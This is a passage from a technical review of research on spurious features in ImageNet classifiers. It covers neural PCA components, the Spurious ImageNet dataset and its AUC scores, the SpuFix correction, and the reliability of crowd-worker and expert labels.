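The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are the neural PCA components. They are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The photographs vary most along $v_1$, second most along $v_2$, and so on.

Because the eigenvectors form a complete set of axes, you can rebuild $\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c$ exactly from its projections onto them. Adding up the entries gives the logit as a sum over components:

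$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle \,\langle \psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c,\, v_l\rangle, \qquad z_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \langle \mathbf{1}, \bar\psi_c\rangle + b_c$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, so $\langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The last two terms sum to the average logit of the class. So $\alpha_l(x)$ is how much component $l$ adds to the logit of this photograph, compared with the average photograph of the class.

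The plate network from earlier has three neurons, for the rim, food and clear glass. Suppose the class contains only the full plate and the empty plate.

| | Rim | Food | Glass | Logit for "plate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, full plate | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Contributions, empty plate | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Component $v_1$ | −0.27 | 0.96 | 0 | |

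Two photographs can differ in only one direction, so there is one component. It combines two neurons because food on a plate also hides part of the rim. Its contribution $\alpha_1$ is +0.75 for the full plate and −0.75 for the empty one, which recovers the logits of 2.8 and 1.3.

In this example, neural PCA would miss the food if every plate had the same amount, because the food's contribution would be entirely in the average and no component would contain it. Singla and Feizi's ranking would put that food neuron near the top. Real cues always vary somewhat in strength, but a cue that hardly varies could still rank too low among the components for anyone to look at it.

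### Pictures grown from grey

To see what a component detects, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image $g$, with every pixel value at 0.5, and change it to maximise the component:

$$\hat{x} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

The search takes 200 steps of gradient ascent. Its budget of 30 restricts how far the image can change, unlike Barlow's budget of 500. Spread evenly over an image of the usual size, a budget of 30 changes each value by about 20 of the 256 brightness steps. The paper keeps the budget small because the feature attacks in earlier work exaggerated the patterns. It also uses a different robust model, trained against several kinds of small alteration at once, because the model's developers claimed that it produced the best images.

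Starting from a grey image is a stricter test than altering a photograph. If you start with a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder and the feeder gets brighter, the component responds to feeders, but the bird may still contribute to the prediction. A grey image contains neither, so if a feeder appears without a bird and the model confidently predicts "hummingbird", the pattern in the image is enough to trigger the class. For the feeder component, the model gave the image grown from grey a "hummingbird" probability of 1.00, rounded to two decimals.

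The picture is still artificial and made to suit one network. It is a reason to suspect a harmful feature, but confirming the suspicion requires photographs.

With 2,048 components per class, there are again about two million candidates. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class and generated a picture for each. They kept the ten per class whose pictures got the highest predicted probability for that class, which left 10,000 components. This selection favours components that could trigger a prediction on their own, whether they show the object or something else. Two researchers then judged the pictures and agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes (230 in the conference version of *Spurious Features Everywhere*).

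### Why the top neurons missed the feeder

Singla and colleagues had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many features as neural PCA. The totals are hard to compare because the two studies used different robust models and criteria. Singla and colleagues also examined five neurons per class, while the neural PCA study examined ten components. A neuron usually counted as spurious if its heatmap fell outside the object, but for a component, the image generated from a grey start also had to show the cue. About 13% of the neurons and 3% of the components met these criteria.

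At least 124 classes must therefore have a spurious neuron but no spurious component. Conversely, 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car", had no spurious neuron.

For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated the top five components using Singla and Feizi's robust model. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons respond to similar photographs and none detects the feeder. For "badger", three of the five neurons have exactly the same top five photographs. For "groom", four of the five neurons are nearly alike, whereas the components include separate ones for the bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes.

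The repetition comes from the way the ranking works. If several neurons respond to a badger's striped face, they all contribute a lot to the average badger's logit, so they can all reach the top five. Nothing in the ranking penalises the overlap. Two components can't overlap in this way, because their strengths are uncorrelated over the photographs of the class:

$$v_l^{\top}\,\Sigma_c\, v_m = 0 \quad \text{for } l \neq m$$

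This makes it less common for two components to share some of their top photographs, but doesn't prevent it. Neuhaus and colleagues counted how often the same photograph appeared in the top five of two different neurons or components. The worst class for neurons had 28 such pairs. The worst class for components was "lumbermill", which had 10, and several of its components show tree trunks and planks.

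A component that is uncorrelated with the others can still respond to more than one thing. When Neuhaus and colleagues sorted new photographs by the feeder component, many of the top ones showed red flowers. This was partly because the collection had few hummingbird feeders, but the picture generated from a grey image also has features of red flowers. The component seems to detect a pattern that feeders and flowers share.

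### 7,500 photographs without the object

To test the cues on real images, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, which has about 9 million photographs. They first looked for photographs that four classifiers all assigned to a class whose object was absent. The classifiers were the robust ResNet-50 and three standard models, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. For each of the four classes they describe in most detail, they checked the 625 photographs with the strongest cue among those the robust model assigned to the class. Between 77 (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car") of the 625 did not show the object, but all four models still assigned them to the class. In the printed examples, the predicted probability of "hummingbird" is between 0.78 and 0.94 for feeders without a bird, and that of "koala" is between 0.36 and 0.74 for plants without a koala.

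The Spurious ImageNet dataset covers 100 of the 322 features, one per class, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class. The cues include graffiti for "freight car", a US flag for "flagpole", a storefront for "bookshop" and handwriting for "quill" (an old type of pen).

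The dataset's score measures how well a classifier separates these photographs from real ones of the class. For each class, it is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the cue:

$$\text{AUC}_c = P\big(p_c(x_{\text{object}}) > p_c(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

The 50 validation photographs and 75 cue photographs form 3,750 pairs. An AUC of 1 means that every object photograph gets a higher class probability than every cue photograph, and 0.5 means that the probability doesn't distinguish the two groups. The robust ResNet-50 scores 0.246 for "Band Aid", so in about three of every four pairs it assigns a higher "Band Aid" probability to the photograph without a band aid. Its mean AUC over the 100 classes is 0.630.

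### More training data helps, but probably by less than it seems

Standard models do better than the robust one. Neuhaus and colleagues scored several architectures in three versions: trained on ImageNet alone, trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, or trained on ImageNet-21k alone. One architecture, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, and the others are convolutional networks.

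| Model | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained to tell a flag from a flagpole can't treat them as the same thing. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 labels removes this distinction and loses some of the benefit. The Swin transformers are an exception. Their scores in Neuhaus and colleagues' table rise with fine-tuning, from 0.808 to 0.877 for the smaller model and from 0.820 to 0.898 for the larger, although Neuhaus and colleagues write that these models also get worse.

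Every photograph in the dataset had to fool at least two of the four classifiers to be included, so these comparisons put those four, and probably similar models, at a disadvantage. The ImageNet-only versions of the three standard classifiers all score below 0.83. Most ImageNet-only models from other families score about 0.85 or more, including an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.851) that is less accurate than ConvNeXt-B. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-101 wasn't used to select photographs and scores only 0.748.

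ConvNeXt-L is a larger relative of ConvNeXt-B, so its gain of 0.107 from pretraining may be inflated. The other three models gain between 0.04 and 0.07, which is probably a better estimate of how much pretraining helps.

Because of this selection, the dataset also can't be used to estimate how often a feeder fools a classifier in general. As a small check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, US flags and canal-side buildings (the cue for "gondola") without using a model to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 predicted the associated class for 6 of the feeders, 7 of the flags and 8 of the buildings. So selection didn't create the effect for this model, but these cues may be unusually strong, and the check didn't include the standard models.

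### A high score can hide wrong predictions

The AUC only compares probabilities, so it can be high even when predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives every quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.90. Its AUC is 1, the maximum, but it labels all the handwriting "quill". In practice, ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gives that label to most of the 75 photographs without one. Neuhaus and colleagues report the share as 71% in one place and 76% in another. For "puck", the AUC is 0.69 and the model gives every cue photograph that label.

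The AUC can also be low because the classifier does poorly on the photographs of the object, such as those where the puck is tiny or missing. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned what a puck looks like.

The share of cue photographs that get the wrong label would be closer to the definition of harm. But ImageNet has no class for handwriting or flags, and the classifier must choose one of its 1,000 labels, so "quill" may be the best available guess for a page of handwriting. In that case, the label matters less than the classifier's confidence. Reporting both numbers would make the results easier to interpret.

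### Adding the cue to a photograph of something else

The cue photographs also contain other things, any of which could have caused the prediction. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) instead changed the cue in an existing picture. They adjusted the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates realistic images from text, so that the generated image activated a chosen component as strongly as possible.

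They altered photographs of a fireboat and an American alligator to maximise a component for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Barlow did not include a causal test of this kind.

Augustin and colleagues did the same with single neurons that Salient ImageNet had labelled spurious. Raising the activation of one neuron for "fiddler crab" added sand to the picture, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, even though the crab itself barely changed. They take this as a strong sign that the sand is a harmful feature. However, they chose these few examples, and the generator might also change small details that a person would overlook but that affect the classifier.

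### SpuFix

Since the logit is a sum of components, you can remove a spurious one without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call their method SpuFix. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever that contribution is positive:

$$z_c^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = z_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for class $c$. Negative contributions are kept because they do not indicate that the cue is present.

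In the plate network, food without a plate has contributions of 0, 2.1 and 0. Its logit for "plate" is 1.6 and its logit for "Petri dish" is −0.5, so food is a harmful spurious feature there.

| Image | Logit for "plate" | $\alpha_1$ | Logit after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plate | 2.8 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| Empty plate | 1.3 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| Food, no plate | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

SpuFix makes a cue less likely to trigger a class on its own. It lowers the plate logit for food without a plate, but not by enough to change the prediction in a network with only two classes. It can't remove the food's whole effect, because $\alpha_1$ is measured from the class average and the average plate has food on it. SpuFix also doesn't help the classifier recognise an object whose usual cue is missing, so the network still classifies an empty plate as a Petri dish. Retraining the last layer on photographs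 with weak cues is meant to address that problem.

To apply SpuFix to another classifier, you need the matching direction among that classifier's own features. Neuhaus and colleagues take the training photographs of the class and look for the direction that varies most closely with the robust model's $\alpha_l$:

$$b_l = \frac{\sum_{x} \big(\tilde\psi_c(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_c\big)\,\alpha_l(x)}{\big\|\sum_{x} \big(\tilde\psi_c(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_c\big)\,\alpha_l(x)\big\|_2}$$

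The tilde marks the other classifier's contributions. The sum gives a large positive weight to photographs where the cue is strong and a negative weight to those where it is weak, so the result is roughly the difference between the two groups. If a class has several spurious components, the matched directions may not be perpendicular, and a least-squares step divides the contributions among them. The method needs no new labels, and it recovers the original components when applied to the robust model.

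The table shows the effect on accuracy and mean AUC. VOLO-D5 and EVA are large vision transformers, and EVA was pretrained on a much bigger collection of images.

| Model | Accuracy | With SpuFix | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
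| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k first | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

(The paper's text gives EVA's accuracy as 91.9%, apparently by mistaking its mean AUC of 0.919 for its accuracy.)

The gain is large for the robust model. Its AUC rises in 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it goes from 0.332 to 0.932. Its accuracy falls by 0.6 points, which Neuhaus and colleagues regard as partly a good sign because some of the new errors are on photographs where the object isn't visible.

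The dataset favours SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues ranked its photographs using the same components that SpuFix cuts. The 30 photographs they collected without using any model provide a fairer test. On these, SpuFix reduced the robust model's wrong predictions from 21 to 7. For the flags, the average probability of "flagpole" fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

For the strongest models, the gain is less than 0.01, partly because they have less to correct and probably also because the matching is imprecise. Hummingbirds at a feeder may differ from others in pose as well as background, so the matched direction can include some of the bird and miss some of the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model because it has almost no downside. That seems reasonable, but a ConvNeXt-L that improves from 0.910 to 0.913 still has nearly all of its original problem. *Corner Cases*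 adds that it is less clear how well such fixes work when the object's size and position change.

### Later uses of the dataset

More recent papers have used Spurious ImageNet or its class list for different tasks, so their results don't extend the 2023 scores to newer models. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the photographs to test how well systems detect images that belong to none of their training classes. They compared twelve methods, most of them older, on a ResNet-50. Their own method, SPROD, measures how far an image's features are from the average features of groups of training images. It had the highest AUC, 85.3%, compared with 83.1% for using the classifier's highest probability.

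These numbers resemble the 2023 scores but measure something different. The 2023 score uses the probability of one particular class, while Zohrabi and colleagues use a single measure of how familiar an image is across all 100 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the real class photographs, SPROD also accepts 58.0% of the cue photographs. The lowest rate among the twelve methods is 52.6%. So distance from the training images doesn't reliably identify photographs that show a cue without its object, at least with these features.

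Hosseini and colleagues tested multimodal language models on the same 100 classes, using ImageNet photographs and cues suggested by GPT-4. For "American alligator", Llama 3.2 recognised the animal 24.7 percentage points more often in the photographs with the most lily pads than in those with the fewest. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap was 17.3 points, for water. These gaps show that a cue helps a model recognise an object, but they don't show that the cue alone triggers a false answer.

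Images of a cue can also be generated, which avoids filtering large numbers of photographs from the internet. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) uses an image generator to produce pictures like those in Spurious ImageNet. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) generates scenes without an ox and measures how well the "ox" logit separates them from real photographs of oxen. For a scene of an Indian person pulling a cart through a savanna, both tested models had an AUC below 0.9. Generated scenes are included whether or not a classifier misclassifies them, which removes the selection effect, but someone has to know the cue well enough to describe it to the generator.

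## How well crowd workers and experts label the features

Most of the results so far depend on people looking at a few pictures and deciding whether a neuron detects the object or something beside it. If they mistake a water neuron for one that detects ducks, the noise test adds noise to the wrong region and a spuriosity ranking sorts the photographs by the wrong feature. Crowd workers made most of these decisions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

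### Can people say what a neuron detects?

In their work on Barlow, Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe neurons of a robust ResNet-50. They ranked classes by the model's error rate and took the 20 highest, 20 from the middle and the 20 lowest. They did this once with the photographs grouped by label and once with them grouped by prediction. For each of the 120 resulting groups, they picked the ten neurons with the highest mutual information with failure, which gave 1,200 sets of pictures. Five workers looked at each set, except 29 that only four saw, so the 312 workers gave 5,971 answers. At 50 cents each, the answers cost about $3,000.

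Each set contained a neuron's most activating photographs, their heatmaps and their feature attacks. Workers described the neuron in up to three words and again in up to 15, then rated how easy this was and how confident they felt. The average ratings were above 3 out of 5 for more than 800 of the 1,200 sets. Workers found the heatmaps most useful in 43.18% of answers, the feature attacks in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and neither in the other 7%. Feature attacks therefore helped in about half of the answers.

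People can find a neuron easy to describe even if no two of them describe it the same way. The paper lists one neuron from the "scuba diver" group among its easy examples, although the short descriptions of it were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

Singla and colleagues measured agreement with Word2Vec, a system that turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u_a$ is the average list for the words in worker $a$'s description, the agreement among five workers is the average similarity over their ten pairs:

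$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{a<b}\frac{u_a\cdot u_b}{\|u_a\|\,\|u_b\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the descriptions point in the same direction and 0 that they're unrelated. The scuba diver neuron scores 0.0 for its short descriptions. The paper prints scores for five neurons that workers found easy and five that they found difficult, and the averages are almost the same:

| | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
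|---|---|---|
| Five easy neurons | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Five difficult neurons | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Ten hand-picked examples can't settle much, but they give no sign that workers agree more about the neurons they find easy.

Singla and colleagues also report that agreement rises with longer descriptions. Some of this increase would happen even if the workers were describing different things. If any two unrelated words have a similarity of $c$, two descriptions of $n$ unrelated words each have a similarity of $nc/(1+(n-1)c)$, because averaging cancels out what is particular to each word. With $c = 0.1$, the similarity is 0.18 for two-word descriptions and 0.47 for eight-word descriptions. Comparing descriptions of different neurons would show how much agreement comes from length alone.

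### Object, other object or background

To label a neuron as core or spurious, people also have to decide whether what they see belongs to the object. Singla and Feizi showed workers two panels. One contained the five photographs that most activated the neuron, with their heatmaps and feature attacks. The other described the class with its name, a definition, a broader category, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. Workers then said whether the red region of the heatmaps was on part of the main object, on some other object or on the background. Either of the last two answers counted as a vote for "spurious", and the majority vote of five workers determined the label.

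Workers also had to rate their confidence and give a reason. Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They rejected short or generic reasons and paid a bonus for detailed ones. The basic pay was 10 cents a task and the reported average was $8 an hour, which works out to about 45 seconds a task.

In their reasons, workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. Singla and Feizi had told workers they could ignore the attacks unless the red region covered several objects, so these counts don't contradict the Barlow study.

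The researchers also printed examples beside the question, such as water in the background of an albatross. "Albatross" was one of the classes workers had to label, and it ended up with a background feature, so some workers may have seen the answer in the example.

Two of the three possible answers count as spurious, so five people answering at random would label 79% of the neurons spurious by majority vote. The actual share was 14%, so the workers weren't answering at random. But someone who chose "main object" every time would have matched the majority on 86% of the neurons, so high agreement between workers would prove little about the quality of their labels.

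Wang and colleagues describe a second round with the same design for the 768 remaining classes, in which 137 workers labelled 3,840 pairs of class and neuron. Each pair received five answers, for a total of 19,200, or about 140 per worker. At 10 cents each, the answers cost $1,920 before fees and bonuses. The 5,800 answers of the first round would have cost another $580, so labelling all 5,000 pairs cost about $2,500, or 50 cents a pair.

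(Singla and Feizi write that their 205 workers completed 5.66 tasks each on average. That multiplies to 1,160, the number of pairs. With five answers per pair, the true average was probably 28.)

### How many labels could be wrong?

Taking the majority vote of five workers corrects many mistakes. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But most neurons are core, so even a small error rate leaves many of them wrongly labelled spurious. The table shows what two levels of accuracy would mean for the 630 pairs that the two rounds labelled spurious.

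| Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of the majority | Core features among the 630 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.2% | 267 (42%) |
| 90% | 99.1% | 38 (6%) |

In the first row, about 385 of the 5,000 pairs are truly spurious, and the vote correctly labels 363 of them. It also wrongly labels 267 (5.8%) of the other 4,615 pairs as spurious.

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, because neither round compared the workers' labels with experts' labels. The real errors probably aren't independent either, since a blurry heatmap can mislead all five workers in the same way, and a vote can't correct an error they all make.

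An expert could check this in two and a half hours by spending 45 seconds on each of 200 randomly chosen spurious pairs. That would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 7 percentage points. Experts can be wrong too, so two or three of them should label the same pairs separately.

### What the 95% figures measure

Both papers also report a success rate of about 95% for checks of whether a neuron's heatmaps focus on the same thing across photographs, rather than whether its label is correct. Singla and Feizi had labelled each neuron from five photographs but wanted to use its activation maps on 65. They therefore showed workers the heatmaps for the top five and bottom five of the 65 photographs and asked whether both groups focused on the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers answered "same".

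Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version on all 5,000 pairs, using the 260 photographs of the class that most activated the neuron. Workers saw three panels of five heatmaps, and the last panel came from the photographs among the 260 that activated the neuron least. The paper is inconsistent about the other ten heatmaps, describing them first as a random sample and then as the ten highest. A pair passed if at least four of the five workers said that all three panels showed the same thing, and no more than one worker marked any given heatmap as out of place in its panel. In total, 4,763 pairs (95.26%) passed.

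For about 95% of the pairs, the heatmaps stay on one visual attribute across many photographs, but this doesn't show that 95% of the labels are right. For example, if workers label a neuron "core" for some bird when it detects the branch the bird sits on, the heatmaps in the second study will fall on a branch in all 15 photographs. The workers will correctly answer "same", and the pair will pass with the wrong label.

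The check still matters for the masks, because no single label would fit a neuron that responded to water in the top five photographs and to beaks in the next 60. The 95% pass rate would be more convincing if workers had also seen a few control panels that secretly mixed two neurons, and had rarely answered "same" for them.

### Three votes to two

Wang and colleagues' website shows the pictures, votes and reasons for every pair. One example pairs the class "alpine ibex", a wild mountain goat, with neuron 389, the third most important neuron for that class.

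| Answer | Confidence (1 to 5) | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The focus is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind |
| Main object | 3 | The red is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The mountain isn't part of the ibex |

The workers voted three to two for "spurious", so that is the label. The two who mention the mountain disagree about whether it is background or a separate object, but both answers count the same. More seriously, the workers all looked at the same five heatmaps, yet some saw the red on the animal and others saw it on the mountain. A clearer definition of "spurious" wouldn't help, because they disagree about what the neuron detects, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex.

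Both workers who were completely confident voted for "spurious", so weighting the votes by confidence gives 13 to 7 instead of 3 to 2. The other classes for which the same neuron is important provide better evidence, and the website links to all of them. If the neuron also responds to mountains with no animal in the picture, the majority was right. It may well be Singla and colleagues' mountain neuron, which is core for "valley" and "volcano".

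By contrast, all five workers answered "main object" for a "barn spider" neuron that Singla and Feizi give as an example, and four of them mentioned the spider's legs. The final label doesn't show how close the vote was, and the 630 spurious pairs include both three-to-two and unanimous votes. The votes are public, so anyone could count the close ones or repeat the spurious gap calculations without those pairs.

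### Hands on a bassoon

Some neurons don't fit any of the answers. Singla and colleagues themselves named the neurons in the Barlow rules they printed. They called one for the bassoon, a long woodwind instrument, "hands and cylindrical bassoon", and one for the titi, a monkey, "brown color, green background". Both names combine the object with its surroundings. Some of the 14 practitioners in the Barlow study also had trouble with such mixtures.

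Workers have to label the bassoon neuron either "core" or "spurious", and both answers cause problems. If most workers answer "core", the hands are left off the list of spurious cues. If most answer "spurious", a spuriosity ranking places photographs with a clearly visible bassoon near the top, along with those that show hands. The spurious gap then partly measures how well the classifier recognises bassoons that are easy to see. A "both" option would at least let researchers exclude these neurons.

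Workers also saw only the photographs that activate a neuron most. Wang and colleagues found that photographs with the weakest responses make a cue easier to interpret because they show what is missing. For a mixed neuron, these might show hands without a bassoon's tube, or a bassoon on a stand, which would help a viewer tell which part matters more.

Other cues, such as gender and race, may have no particular location. These are harder to catch with the form, because all three answers are places in the picture. Suppose a network recognises a "baseball player" partly because the person looks male. The heatmap would fall on the player, so careful workers would answer "main object" and the cue would get the label "core". The same could happen with lighting or photographic style, which affect both the object and its background.

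The definition stops working when the class isn't an object. Wang and colleagues inspected the 15 most important neurons for each gender and race label in UTKFace and found a suit and tie for "male", the colour pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian". Glasses clearly aren't part of being Indian, but it's much less clear which parts of a face are "part of" a gender, so someone has to decide what the classifier should be allowed to use.

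### Six photographs and no heatmap

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took a different approach. They first reduced the number of neurons that anyone has to look at. An ordinary ResNet-50 uses all 2,048 neurons for every class. They kept the neurons and trained a new final layer in which most of the weights are exactly zero, using a method known as the elastic net:

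$$\min_{\beta}\ \text{loss}(\beta)+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

$\beta$ contains the weights, $\|\beta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ divides it between the two terms. Shrinking a weight from 0.01 to 0 reduces $\|\beta\|_1$ by as much as shrinking another from 1.00 to 0.99, so this term sets weights that barely help the predictions to zero.

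The network loses little accuracy with about 20 to 30 neurons per class. The table also shows results for networks in which each class may use only the ten neurons with the largest weights, or only the others.

| Model | Final layer | All neurons | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
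| Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

The third row is relevant to Salient ImageNet, which also uses a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary final layer. Such a network keeps less than half of its accuracy when it uses only ten neurons per class, and it is more accurate when it uses all the others instead. Singla and Feizi labelled only five neurons per class, so their labels probably leave out much of what the network uses. The comparison isn't exact, because they ranked neurons by average contribution and not by weight alone.

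To test whether a sparse layer is easier to understand, Wong and colleagues showed workers feature visualisations for five neurons that a robust network uses for some class, along with the neurons' weights, but didn't tell them the class. Workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the network would most strongly assign to that class. They chose correctly in 63.02% of the tasks for the sparse layer and 35.61% for the ordinary one, compared with 33.33% expected from guessing.

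The two layers use the same neurons, so this doesn't mean that the sparse network's neurons have clearer meanings. One likely reason for the difference is that five neurons are a good part of the 39 or so that a class uses on average in this network's sparse layer, but only a small part of those a class uses in the ordinary layer.

Wong and colleagues studied spurious cues in a standard ResNet-50. For each of the two final layers, they chose 1,000 pairs of classes that share an important neuron. Workers saw the three photographs from each class that most activated the neuron. They said whether all six had a pattern in common, described it, and decided for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Each task went to five workers at 7 cents, and the final answer was a majority vote weighted by confidence.

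They used two classes because photographs of one class have too much in common. Three photographs of snorkels probably all show water, a face and a mask. If the other three show a different object and also contain water, a worker can rule out the face and the mask.

Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the ordinary one, but judged a smaller share of those patterns spurious. Wong and colleagues then edited photographs to test some of the cues. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". These edits are direct evidence that the network uses those cues, although the researchers chose the examples.

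Singla and Feizi object that the workers saw no highlighted region. Even photographs from two classes can have several things in common, so a worker may describe the wrong one. For example, adding a second class of outdoor scenes wouldn't necessarily separate the sky, water and ground in Barlow's row of photographs. Heatmaps make this mistake less likely, but it can still happen, as with the ibex.

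Singla and Feizi also write that the method can't analyse failures of standard models, but the study of spurious cues seems to contradict this because it used a standard model. A fairer criticism is that replacing the final layer changes the network, so a cue found in the sparse version may matter less in the original. Wong and colleagues report that their edits caused errors in the original in some cases.

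Their third crowd study used photographs that a robust network misclassified because of a single neuron, meaning that setting this neuron to zero corrected the answer. Workers saw each photograph with visualisations of two neurons. One was the neuron that most favoured the correct class, and the other was either the neuron that caused the error or, as a control, a neuron chosen at random. Workers said that the neuron that caused the error matched the photograph in 70.70% of cases, and the random neuron in only 16.63%. So people do see in the photograph what the neuron responds to, and they aren't just agreeing with whatever visualisation they are shown.

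### Two researchers and 10,000 pictures

Neuhaus and colleagues used two machine learning researchers instead of crowd workers to screen the ten neural PCA components per class. The researchers took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and cut an initial 337 candidates to 322.

A crowd worker spent about 45 seconds on a single neuron, while the researchers spent about a tenth of that time on each component. The researchers could work faster because they didn't have to write reasons and already knew what to look for. Most components were also easy to rule out as spurious, because the image generated from a grey starting image showed a recognisable part of the object.

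The researchers understood the method much better than crowd workers would, but they were also testing their own system. Cutting 337 candidates to 322 removed some doubtful ones, but it gives no information about the other 9,663 components, where a second person might have found spurious ones that the screening missed. For Spurious ImageNet, missing some is less harmful than including wrong ones, because each cue also had to fool classifiers in real photographs. Salient ImageNet used its labels in masks and rankings without such a test.

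No one has had experts and crowd workers label the same features, so it isn't possible to say which group is more accurate.

### Replacing the workers with models

Wang and colleagues think that human involvement is a strength of their method, because someone has to decide which cues a classifier should ignore. They estimate that with a good interface a person needs only 30 to 40 seconds per class. But they also suggest two ways to do without people, which they don't test. You could list possible cues in words and let CLIP sort the photographs by how well they match each one. Or you could have a segmentation model outline the object and calculate how much of the activation map falls inside:

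$$q=\frac{\sum_p m_p\,o_p}{\sum_p m_p}$$

Here $m_p$ is the value of the neural activation map at pixel $p$, and $o_p$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. If $q$ is below one half, most of the map lies outside the object, and the neuron gets the label "spurious".

This could settle cases like the ibex, where people disagree about where the red is. It would fail for small objects, because one cell of the map covers about 32 by 32 pixels. A puck 16 pixels wide fills only 20% of a cell, so $q$ can't be above about 0.2 even if the neuron detects pucks perfectly. It would also fail for the cougar behind wires, because the wires lie largely inside the animal's outline, so the wire neuron could get the label "core".

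*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) criticises human labelling as extremely expensive and subjective, and says the subjectivity can produce cues that accompany a class only by chance. The cost argument isn't very convincing when 5,000 labels cost about $2,500. The paper's automatic method finds cues such as a computer mouse for "laptop" and a fork for "apple pie". Removing these spurious attributes one at a time improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images about as much as removing those from human labelling, or more. This shows that the automatic cues are useful, but it doesn't measure whether people would agree that they are spurious.

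In SpurLens, GPT-4 suggests the cues and an object detector finds them in the photographs. Hosseini and colleagues had people check a random sample of the detector's results, and the checkers agreed with about 93% on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. These figures measure how well the detector judges whether a cue is in the photograph. GPT-4 is also used to filter out cues that are part of the object, such as "screen" for "laptop", a decision that crowd workers made for Salient ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues found substantial overlap between GPT-4's suggestions and those of other language models, but models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

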